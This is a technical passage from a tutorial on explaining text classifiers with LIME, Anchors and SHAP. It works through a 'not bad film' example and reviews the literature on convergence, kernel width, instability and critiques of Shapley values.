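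A surrogate with an extra term for "not" and "bad" occurring together would fit all the copies exactly and give "film" a coefficient of zero. A plain linear model fitted to all eight versions with equal weight would also give "film" a coefficient of zero. Its coefficients would be +0.30, 0 and 0, the same as the Integrated Gradients scores.

LIME's coefficients also add up to 0.30, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full and the empty text, but this is a coincidence. The surrogate predicts 0.53 for the full text and 0.23 for the empty text, while the classifier gives 0.80 and 0.50. Both predictions are 0.27 too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. LIME doesn't guarantee completeness, and its surrogate can be wrong even about the text it explains.

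More copies would not help here. They would make the average result more precise, but the average is what gives "film" its negative score.

### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME returns when the number of copies is very large. They studied the default software without the selection of *K* words and proved that the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings.

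When the kernel is very wide and the text has many words, the coefficient of word *j* is approximately proportional to

E[*f* | word *j* present] − (1/*d*) Σ E[*f* | word *k* present]

where the sum runs over all the other words. A word scores highly if the classifier's average output is higher when that word survives than when a typical other word does.

The exact formula is linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler functions, its LIME coefficients are the sum of theirs. This helps with models such as random forests, which average many decision trees, and it also shows where the scores for "not bad film" come from. As the section on gradients showed, the example classifier can be written as

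*f* = 0.5 − 0.1*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.8*nb*

where *n* and *b* are 1 if "not" and "bad" are present. For a function that only registers whether one word is present, LIME gives that word exactly 1 and every other word 0, so it reproduces the −0.1 and −0.4 correctly. All the distortion is in the product *nb*. With three words and the default settings, LIME gives a product of two words 0.59 for each of them and −0.17 for the third word. "Not" therefore scores −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.37, and "film" scores 0.8 × (−0.17) = −0.14.

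If "not bad film" were part of a review with 30 distinct words and the classifier ignored the other 27 as well, the same calculation would give average scores of +0.41 for "not", +0.11 for "bad" and almost exactly zero for "film". Mardaoui and Garreau prove more generally that, for wide kernels, words outside the product get coefficients that shrink in proportion to 1/*d*. Nonzero scores for words the classifier ignores are therefore mainly a problem for very short texts, such as search queries, headlines and product tags.

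The analysis gives reassuring results for two kinds of simple classifier, one of which is a small decision tree that tests for particular words. Mardaoui and Garreau's example tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave high scores to these three words and scores near zero to the rest. The highest score was for "food", which the tree tests first.

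The other is a linear model on TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in others. With a very wide kernel, a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because the software that computes TF-IDF rescales each document's vector to the same length, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In 100 runs on a review, the coefficients under the default settings were close to these predictions, even though the default kernel is not very wide.

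Both results are for classifiers that ignore word order, so they offer little assurance about BERT. The proof of convergence is also little help in choosing the number of copies. Its bound grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and for 30 words at the default kernel width it requires more than 10⁸⁰ copies, though the experiments show that far fewer can suffice.

### Recovering the words that simple models use

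Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that the words behind each prediction were known. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME listed ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each set. On average, these included over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

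Two other methods did worse. One, following Baehrens and colleagues, trained a smooth imitation of the whole classifier and took its gradients. It recovered few of the right words, probably because a model with so many features is hard to imitate across all inputs. The other repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed. It did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often changes nothing. LIME avoids that problem by removing many words at once.

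This is good evidence that LIME works on sparse models that count words, but it has less bearing on everyday use. The test used 15,000 copies per review, three times the software's default, and settings tuned by cross-validation. It also measured only recall, the share of the right words that appeared in the list. If a model used four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would have 100% recall, so a score like the one for "film" would not have lowered the result.

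### Kernel width can change a word's sign

The kernel width determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed. The table shows the average scores for "not bad film" at three widths.

| Kernel width | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.42 | +0.12 | −0.27 |
| 25 (default) | +0.37 | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| 50 | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

At width 50, "bad" changes from weak evidence for "positive" to weak evidence against it, because the wider kernel gives more weight to copies with one word or none, where "bad" lowers the probability of "positive". Neither sign is a mistake, since "bad" raises that probability when "not" is present and lowers it when "not" is absent, and the width determines how much each case counts.

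Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect in a real review, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 10 on the software's scale and a positive one above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they do not find the default satisfactory. According to the documentation of ELI5, which includes its own version of LIME, a different neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations. A sensible precaution is to repeat the explanation at half and double the default width, and to draw no conclusion about the direction of a word's effect if its coefficient changes sign.

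A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local, but the ridge penalty distorts the table's scores at width 10. At that width, only copies missing just one word keep much weight, so the scores would otherwise approach the occlusion scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0. The three two-word copies have a total weight of about 309, but the single full text, which is needed to show how much each deletion changes the classifier's output, has a weight of 1. A penalty of 1 is large enough to overwhelm it. Without the penalty, the scores would be about +0.65, +0.35 and −0.05.

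### Different runs, different explanations

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text and classifier can produce different explanations. The difference is negligible for a three-word text, since 5,000 copies repeat most versions hundreds of times. But a review with 100 distinct words has about 10³⁰ versions, so two runs will have almost no heavily shortened versions in common. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this randomness, but later tests found it less stable.

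Burger and colleagues varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. They used BERT and two related models on three sets of texts of different lengths. Average similarity to the default explanation was 82% and 84% on two of the sets. On the third, IMDB film reviews, it was 71.5%, and explanations were least stable with fewer than 4,000 copies. They found that longer texts need more copies, and that earlier studies using only 500 had overstated how unstable LIME is. Because these averages include runs with far fewer than 5,000 copies, they understate the confidence a user can have when the number is fixed at 5,000.

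*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME 100 times on one newsgroup post and counted how often each word reached the top three. *S-LIME* (2021) ran a similar test on tabular medical data. Each run listed five features, but only three appeared consistently across 100 runs.

Counting in this way is also the simplest method for users. After ten runs with different seeds, only the words that appear every time are worth reporting. To limit queries, a user can instead save the outputs from one run and estimate the variation by refitting the surrogate on random resamples of them.

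The software also returns the fit's R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. For "not bad film" it is about 0.64. A low R² means that a sum of separate word effects describes the classifier badly near this text, so the coefficients need more caution than usual. Stability between runs does not guarantee a good fit, and the score for "film" is wrong even though it is almost identical in every run. With every LIME explanation, it is therefore worth reporting the variation between seeds, the R², and the surrogate's prediction for the full text beside the classifier's own.

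### Remedies for instability

Using more copies reduces the random variation. Quadrupling their number usually halves it, but takes four times as much computation. *S-LIME* adds copies until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable. Scoring sentences instead of words also helps, because there are fewer coefficients to estimate.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed or choosing the copies by a deterministic rule. A fixed seed lets other people reproduce an explanation, which is valuable in an audit. But it hides the instability without reducing it, because another seed could still rank different words highest.

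Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute LIME's instability to the combination of tiny weights and the ridge penalty, which also distorts the scores for "not bad film" at width 10. When they ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 copies each time, the overlap between the important regions was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME draws copies from everywhere and then ignores most of them. GLIME instead builds the weights into the sampling, drawing mostly copies close to the original and weighting them all equally. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME but needs far fewer copies.

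This diagnosis probably matters less for text at the default settings. In the GLIME analysis, an image with half of its 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, because the formula measures distance by the number of hidden regions. LIME's software uses cosine distance, which gives a half-deleted text a weight of 0.50. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that a penalty of 1 has a negligible effect when LIME uses 5,000 copies of a text with a few dozen distinct words. For text, instability at the default width is therefore more likely to come from too few copies for the number of words. GLIME's approach becomes useful when the user wants a narrow kernel.

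With one particular choice of weights, described in the next section, the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

### SP-LIME: choosing which texts to show

Few people will read hundreds of explanations. SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick", selects a small set of explained texts that together cover the words the classifier relies on most:

1. Explain every text in a collection, and put the absolute coefficients in a table *W* with one row per text and one column per word.
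2. Give each word *j* an overall importance, *I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ).
3. Pick the text whose explanation contains the words with the highest total importance.
4. Pick the text that adds the most importance from words not yet covered, and repeat until the set has the desired size.

If "refund" has a coefficient of 0.4 in each of ten complaints, its importance is √(10 × 0.4) = 2. Once the set includes one of those complaints, adding another gains no further coverage for "refund", so SP-LIME picks texts that add other important words. Finding the best set takes too much computation for large collections, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

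Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection with simulated users. They added ten artificial words that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least 5 points. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest that relied less on such words. Across 800 trials, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME explanations of the selected texts than with LIME explanations of random texts, especially when shown only a few. Their experiments with people, covered in a later section, also favoured the selection.

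By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen texts and shows five. At 5,000 copies each, this takes five million queries, so it is practical only for small or local models. The selection favours words that matter in many texts. A serious fault that affects only a few texts, such as a rare surname that triggers a fraud warning, has little importance in step 2 and may not appear in the five shown.

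### Anchors: rules instead of scores

Anchors, which dates from 2018, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a rule, called an anchor: a set of words that nearly always keeps the label the same. Its precision is the share of altered texts containing those words that get the original label:

Prec(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* contains all the words in *A*)

Here *f* returns a label instead of a probability. Coverage is the share of altered texts that contain the rule's words. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is very likely to exceed a chosen threshold. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) explains that for text, this means finding the shortest rule that is precise enough, because each additional word makes the rule apply to fewer texts.

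In the running example, suppose the classifier returns "positive" for probabilities above 0.5, and the sampling removes each word outside the rule half of the time. "Not" and "bad" each have a precision of only 0.5 alone, because the label is positive only when both are present. Together they have a precision of 1, because the label is positive with or without "film". The anchor is therefore {not, bad}, with a coverage of 0.25. It treats the two words as a unit, whereas LIME's linear model gives each word a separate weight.

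Testing every set of words is impossible for longer texts. Madsen and colleagues describe the usual search, which starts with single words, keeps the most promising candidates and extends each by one word at a time. This can take many queries, and *MAnchors* is designed to reduce the number by reusing rules found for earlier texts.

An anchor also doesn't show which of its words matters more, or which words count against the label. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews in which a four-word anchor for a positive label has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The same paper proves that Anchors gives meaningful results for simple if-then classifiers, except that it can leave out a word the classifier relies on if the word occurs too many times in the text. At least one copy of such a word is likely to survive random deletions, so adding the word to the rule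 gains little precision.

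## SHAP and the estimation of Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a classifier's output among the words of a text using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to split a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are words, and the earnings of a set of words are the classifier's output when the text contains only those words.

### Averaging over every order

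A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty text. Whatever the order, each word is added at its original position, so "bad" always comes between "not" and "film". The table shows the effects for the running example.

| Order of entry | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
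| film, not, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.30** | **0** | **0** |

Each row adds up to 0.30, the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts, so the averages also add up to 0.30. Shapley values therefore always have completeness.

Many orders share the same step. "Not" has the same effect after "bad, film" as after "film, bad". Grouping the orders by the set *S* of words already present gives the usual formula for *n* words:

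φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't contain word *i*.

Shapley values split credit between redundant words, whereas occlusion can give them none. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither "superb" nor "wonderful" and 0.95 with either or both. Occlusion scores both words zero, because removing one leaves the probability at 0.95. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word enters first adds 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.225 over the two orders.

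### The example's results side by side

| Method | not | bad | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Gradient, gradient times input | +0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME, default settings | +0.37 | +0.07 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

"Bad" scores zero even though removing it from the review lowers the probability by 0.40. Occlusion measures only the case in which "not" is present. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the case in which "not" is absent, where adding "bad" lowers the probability by 0.40, so the two effects cancel. "Film" also scores zero, but because it never has any effect. Readers can't tell the two words apart from the Shapley values alone, but they could if occlusion scores were shown beside them.

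Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because of a result from game theory. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined a function that agrees with *v* wherever every word is fully present or absent and is linear in each word separately:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *v*(*S*) × Π *x*ⱼ (for words in *S*) × Π (1 − *x*ⱼ) (for the rest)

The number *x*ⱼ is the probability that word *j* is present. For "not bad film", the sum simplifies to 0.5 − 0.1*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.8*nb*, the formula that the earlier sections used for gradients. Owen's theorem states that

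φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*t*, …, *t*) d*t*

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the derivative as the expected effect of adding word *i* when each other word is present with probability *t*. For "bad", this effect is −0.4 + 0.8*t*, which is negative when "not" is present with probability below one half, positive when that probability is above one half, and zero on average.

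Integrated Gradients calculates this same integral along the line from an empty baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show that the two kinds of score coincide for any multilinear function. Neural networks are not multilinear in their embeddings, so the scores usually differ. When the earlier section replaced *n* with *n*², the Integrated Gradients scores changed to +0.43 and −0.13, but the Shapley values stay at +0.30 and 0 because they depend only on the eight texts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare the two methods on (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 in proportion to the inputs, into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

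### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee consider every explanation that consists of a base value plus one number per feature. They list three properties that such an explanation should have:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the model's output for the text.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every context, its score does not fall.

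A theorem in "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" states that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the classifier's output for the text being explained. LIME violates this with its default settings, since its surrogate predicted 0.53 for a review that the classifier scored 0.80.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the theorem is wrong as stated, because a method that always adds the words in one fixed order, using a single row of the table of orders, also has the three properties. This method violates symmetry, the requirement that two features with the same effect in every context get the same score. Lundberg and Lee had argued that symmetry was redundant, although their earlier version of the theorem, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), included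 it. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, and few people would object to the requirement.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is the average of +5 and −3, which is +1. In the other story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together earned $5 for the best result. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Only 30 people judged one story and 52 the other, so this is modest evidence that Shapley values match intuitions about fairness. The evidence concerns plausibility, because the participants already knew how each model worked.

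### What "absent" means

The theorem assumes a given *v*(*S*), the output for each set of words *S*. It does not specify how to choose *v*, and a classifier has no built-in output for a text with unknown words.

Instead of deleting a hidden word, the user can assume that it is equally likely to be present or absent and average the outputs. In the running example, the output with nothing known is then the average of 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.80, or 0.45. Knowing that "not" is present raises this to 0.60, while knowing that "bad" is present leaves it at 0.45. The Shapley values become +0.25 for "not", +0.10 for "bad" and 0 for "film". "Bad" now counts as evidence for "positive", although the classifier, review and formula are unchanged.

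Sundararajan and Najmi list several definitions of *v* in the literature and argue that their variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. Their examples include:

- **Conditional expectation:** average the output over inputs that share the known features, so that the known words determine which hidden words are likely.
- **Baseline Shapley:** replace each hidden feature with its value in one baseline input.
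- **Random baseline Shapley:** average the baseline version over many baselines drawn from data.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation of the model's output given the known features. To estimate it, Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and draws values for the hidden ones from the data without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee state this assumption, but someone who knows only the definition could easily think that the software accounts for relationships between words.

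SHAP's text masker, the component that hides words, returns a single altered text without averaging, according to its documentation. A SHAP explanation of a text classifier is therefore normally a form of baseline Shapley, with mask tokens as the baseline.

### Kernel SHAP as LIME with other weights

Calculating Shapley values exactly for 20 words takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the text. Kernel SHAP estimates them with LIME's procedure, a weighted linear regression on shortened copies. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if there is no penalty on the coefficients and each copy that keeps *s* of *n* words has the weight

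π = (*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*))

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The weight is infinite for the full and empty texts, so the surrogate has to match both exactly.

The running example shows why this works. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the scores of "not", "bad" and "film". Matching the empty text fixes the base value at 0.50, and matching the full text requires *a* + *b* + *c* = 0.30. The other six texts each have a weight of 1/3, so the regression minimises the plain sum of their squared errors. Using the constraint to simplify the two-word texts gives

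(*a* + 0.1)² + (*a* − 0.7)² + (*b* + 0.4)² + (*b* − 0.4)² + 2*c*²

The score *a* must be as close as possible to both −0.1 and 0.7, the two effects of "not" in the table of orders, so its best value is their average, 0.30. In the same way, *b* and *c* are both 0, and the three scores add up to 0.30 as required. Least squares produces averages, and the kernel makes them match the averages in Shapley's formula.

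With 20 words, the weights are very uneven. The LIME column uses its default kernel width.

| Words left | Number of such texts | Kernel SHAP weight of each | LIME weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.0028 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.000016 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 15,504 | 0.000016 | 0.87 |
| 18 | 190 | 0.0028 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

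A text with ten words left has a weight of about one in a million. The 40 texts with one word left or one word missing carry 30% of the total finite weight, and together with the 380 that have two left or two missing, they carry 45%. A user with a limited budget should run the classifier on these 420 texts first and sample from the rest.

Kernel SHAP's weights are also symmetric, so a review cut to a single word counts as much as one with a single word missing. LIME's weights favour texts close to the original. Kernel SHAP is therefore not local in LIME's sense, and it relies heavily on some of the strangest inputs a classifier can receive. The drop in accuracy that Pham and colleagues measured with half the words deleted is a reason to be wary of those inputs, though they didn't test single words.

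Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with direct sampling of Shapley values on two decision trees, a dense one using all 10 of its features and a sparse one using 3 of 100. Over 200 repeated estimates, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model calls than direct sampling for the same accuracy, particularly with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. LIME's kernel changed the size of the effects in the sparse tree and reversed the direction of some in the dense tree. Neither tree took text as input, so the savings could differ for a neural text classifier.

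### Sampling orders

Another way to estimate Shapley values is to average each word's effect over some randomly drawn orders instead of all of them, as SHAP's Permutation explainer does. One order of *n* words takes *n* + 1 model calls, including those for the full and empty texts, and produces one effect for every word. These effects always add up to the right total, so completeness holds after a single order and does not show that the estimate is accurate.

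For "not", each random order gives either −0.10 or +0.70, a standard deviation of 0.40, so the standard error after 100 random orders is 0.04. Following each order with its reverse helps a great deal. If "not" enters before "bad" in one order, it enters after "bad" in the reverse, so a single pair of orders gives exactly +0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad". This method is exact whenever words interact only two at a time, and it usually still reduces the error when larger groups interact.

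Using ten orders for a 300-word review takes about 3,000 calls, ten times as many as occlusion but fewer than LIME's default. The individual effects are worth keeping because a word whose effects range from −0.40 to +0.40 can have the same average as one whose effects are always zero.

### How the SHAP library explains text

For text, the SHAP library offers the Partition explainer, which assigns credit to spans of text before individual tokens. It works as follows:

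1. The masker splits the text into tokens and groups neighbouring ones into a tree, such as "not bad" and "film", then "not" and "bad".
2. The explainer treats the two halves of the text as two players and runs the classifier on each half alone.
3. Each half's credit is the average of its effects with the other half hidden and with it visible.
4. The explainer divides each half in the same way, once with the rest of the text hidden and once with it visible.

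SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook describes the results as Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in nested groups. The grouping limits which combinations of words have to be run through the classifier, and many of those combinations contain whole phrases. With a balanced tree of groups, the number of calls to the classifier grows with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with every added word.

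The tree can affect the scores, although both possible trees return +0.30, 0 and 0 in the running example. Suppose a classifier reacts to "not too shabby" only when all three words are present. Each word then has a Shapley value of one third. A tree that first separates "shabby" from "not too" gives "shabby" a half and the other two words a quarter each, because the credit is split equally between "shabby" and the pair.

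*Winter Values Presentation* notes that a calculation over nested groups produces what game theorists call Winter values, and that the Partition explainer allowed only trees that split in two. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), a version from June 2025 added a Coalition explainer and the option of Winter values. A user who can supply the groups could divide a document into paragraphs, sentences and words, a structure that is easier to defend to a reader than an automatically generated tree.

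The number of calls matters more than the tree for long texts. The default limit is 500 calls in a published copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, but completing the calculation for 300 tokens takes tens of thousands, even with a balanced tree. The program divides the spans with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it spreads the remaining credit for each undivided span over that span's tokens. In a long review, a run of neighbouring words with identical scores is therefore probably a span that the program never divided. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook describes this as acceptable for text, where credit for a phrase makes sense, but not for tables of data. The user can raise the limit for a single important passage.

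The masker replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none. It can also replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask. These defaults determine what "absent" means, so the earlier advice to repeat an explanation with a second removal rule applies here.

SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* explains a BERT emotion classifier's log-odds of "sadness" for the text "i didnt feel humiliated". The log-odds are −1.84 for the fully masked text, a probability of about 14%, and 5.63 for the complete text, which is over 99%. The scores are 6.54 for "humiliated", 1.22 for "feel", −0.20 for "i" and −0.09 for "didnt". Added to the base value of −1.84, they give 5.63. The score near zero for "didnt" suggests that the classifier ignores the negation, but it could also come from opposite effects that cancel, as with "bad". Running the classifier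 on "i feel humiliated" would show which explanation is right.

### Linear, Deep and Gradient SHAP

The members of the SHAP family that use a model's internals are faster, but they estimate different quantities. Linear SHAP needs only the weights. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ])

where *w*ᵢ is its weight and E[*x*ᵢ] its average value in a background dataset. Suppose a linear complaint detector gives "refund" a weight of 1.5, and the word occurs in 10% of messages. A message containing it scores 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = +1.35. If "thanks" has a weight of −0.8 and occurs in 60% of messages, a message without it scores −0.8 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.48 for its absence. Linear SHAP can thus give credit to words that aren't in the text, which masking can't do. The SHAP library also has an option that takes correlations between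 features into account.

Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT's backward pass using rates of change derived from the Shapley values of each small component. According to SHAP's package description, the software also uses a set of background examples instead of DeepLIFT's single baseline and has rules for operations such as softmax and multiplication.

Combining exact Shapley values for the parts of a network doesn't always give exact values for the whole network. The small layer in the previous section on DeepLIFT computed 3 × ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1), with inputs of 2 and 1. With a baseline of zero, Deep SHAP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT, 8 and −2. The true Shapley values are 7.5 and −1.5, which can be calculated from just four outputs: 0 with neither input, 9 with *x*₁ alone, 0 with *x*₂ alone and 6 with both. Both pairs of scores add up to 6, so a completeness check would not detect the difference.

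Like AttnLRP, Deep SHAP can give different scores when a network arranges the same calculation differently. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in a product of three equal inputs, the input the network multiplies last gets half the credit instead of a third.

Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from a background dataset:

φᵢ = E[ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ ]

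Each sample uses a random baseline *x*′ and a random position α on the line between *x*′ and the text. One backward pass then gives a term for every number in the embeddings. With enough samples, the scores add up to the output for the text minus the average output for the baselines.

Gradient SHAP estimates an average of Integrated Gradients scores over random baselines. Sarpong and Commey identify Integrated Gradients with the Aumann-Shapley value, another rule from economics. The averaged scores equal Shapley values only in special cases, such as multilinear functions. Random baselines are also hard to interpret for text. If the baselines are other reviews, the method compares each token with the token at the same position in another review, which may be unrelated. A mask baseline is easier to interpret, but with a single baseline, Gradient SHAP is a randomly sampled version of Integrated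 Gradients.

### Should hidden words depend on visible ones?

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or independent removal because each has a serious defect. Conditional removal fills gaps realistically, but it can give credit to words that don't affect the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier responds only to "balloons". Because "balloons" often follows "hot air", revealing "hot air" raises the expected output, and "hot air" receives some of the credit.

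Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a linear model of diabetes progression trained on 442 patients. Seven of the ten features had no effect on the model, but conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores. Estimating the conditional average from the training data also made the scores sensitive to noise. When a tiny amount of noise made every patient's values unique, all ten features got identical scores. Any single value was then enough to identify the patient, so whichever feature was added first received all the credit. Long texts have a similar problem because few texts share even a handful of words in the same positions.

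*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports the argument for conditional values, which can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through a proxy. An auditor may want to detect this, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhoods to exclude people by race. Independent removal never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores, which is good for debugging, but it runs the model on combinations of features that do not occur in the data. The paper cites work in which a model discriminated on real inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP produces, so the explanation concealed the discrimination.

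They also found that conditional scores depend on whether redundant features count separately. To put their argument in terms of text, suppose a classifier flags a message only if it mentions both a delay and Hong Kong. If "Hong Kong" is one unit, "delayed" and "Hong Kong" score a half each. If "Hong" and "Kong" are separate units, and each always appears with the other, "delayed" scores two thirds and the other two a sixth each. The classifier's behaviour is the same, but "delayed" scores higher because of how the user split the text.

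For most work on text classifiers, independent removal with a stated mask is more useful, because the question is usually what this classifier does with these words. Sundararajan and Najmi defend a version of it. They show that baseline Shapley is the only method with a particular set of properties if the axioms apply to the model's function and the baseline is fixed. These properties include zero scores for features the model ignores, and scores that never fall when a feature's value rises in a model that responds positively to it. The result removes the ambiguity about *v*, but someone still has to choose the baseline. They see that choice as useful flexibility. For example, a rejected loan applicant could get an explanation with a baseline of the same age, so that age, which the applicant can't change, gets no credit.

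### Does an average answer the question?

Other objections apply whichever removal rule the user chooses. Kumar and colleagues question additivity, the axiom that if two games are added together, each player's scores add too. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Additivity suits models that add up separate effects. But if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

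They also doubt that averaging answers the questions people ask. An explanation usually contrasts what happened with one alternative, whereas a Shapley value combines many contrasts. Someone who wants to change the result needs one particular contrast. The author of "not bad film" might see that "bad" scores zero and delete it, which would lower the probability to 0.40 and change the label to negative. Shapley values, however, are meant to divide the output fairly, and occlusion already measures the effect of deleting a word. It is a mistake to read a Shapley value as that effect, but a chart of word scores does little to prevent it.

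Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They prove that, for some functions, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero value, a relevant one has a value of zero, or an irrelevant one outranks a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends such results to Boolean functions with any number of variables. Better estimation would not fix these problems, because they occur in the exact values.

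An invented example illustrates the dispute. A filter labels a message "complaint" if it contains "broken" or lacks "thanks", and it receives "broken, thanks". Because "broken" alone guarantees the label, "thanks" is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. If hidden words are equally likely to be present or absent, the Shapley values are +0.375 for "broken" and −0.125 for "thanks". The negative score is misleading to someone asking what determined this label, but reasonable to someone asking which way "thanks" generally pushes the filter.

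*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already drawn this distinction. In one of its examples, "good" and "nice" have similar Shapley values, and the value of "very" is about a third that of "nice". A minimal sufficient set explains the same prediction differently. The work treats both explanations as valid, because Shapley values describe average importance over variations of the text, while a minimal set describes what the model used for that text alone.

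This answer works better for irrelevant features with small scores than for relevant features that score zero or rank below irrelevant ones. In the latter cases, a reader who uses the ranking to decide which words to examine would choose the wrong ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the cause is counting every set of features, including some that should not affect an explanation, and concludes that any tool based on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed. That conclusion goes further than the proofs, which show that functions with misleading Shapley values exist but not how often trained text classifiers behave like them. The proofs are still a good reason to check an important ranking with Anchors or by deleting a few words.

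### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Any method that gives one number per word has to divide the joint effect of "not bad" between the words, while interaction methods report it separately. For the running example, they would report the terms already in the formula: −0.10 for "not", −0.40 for "bad" and a further +0.80 for the two together, which add up to 0.30. These terms explain the review better than any row of the table of methods because they show that each word alone counts against "positive" but the two together count towards it.

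The size of an interaction is a second derivative of Owen's multilinear function. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes two older measures as averages of this derivative. The Shapley interaction index averages it along the line where all words have the same probability of being present, and the Banzhaf interaction index averages it over all combinations of probabilities. In the example, the derivative for "not" and "bad" is 0.80 everywhere, so both indices are +0.80.

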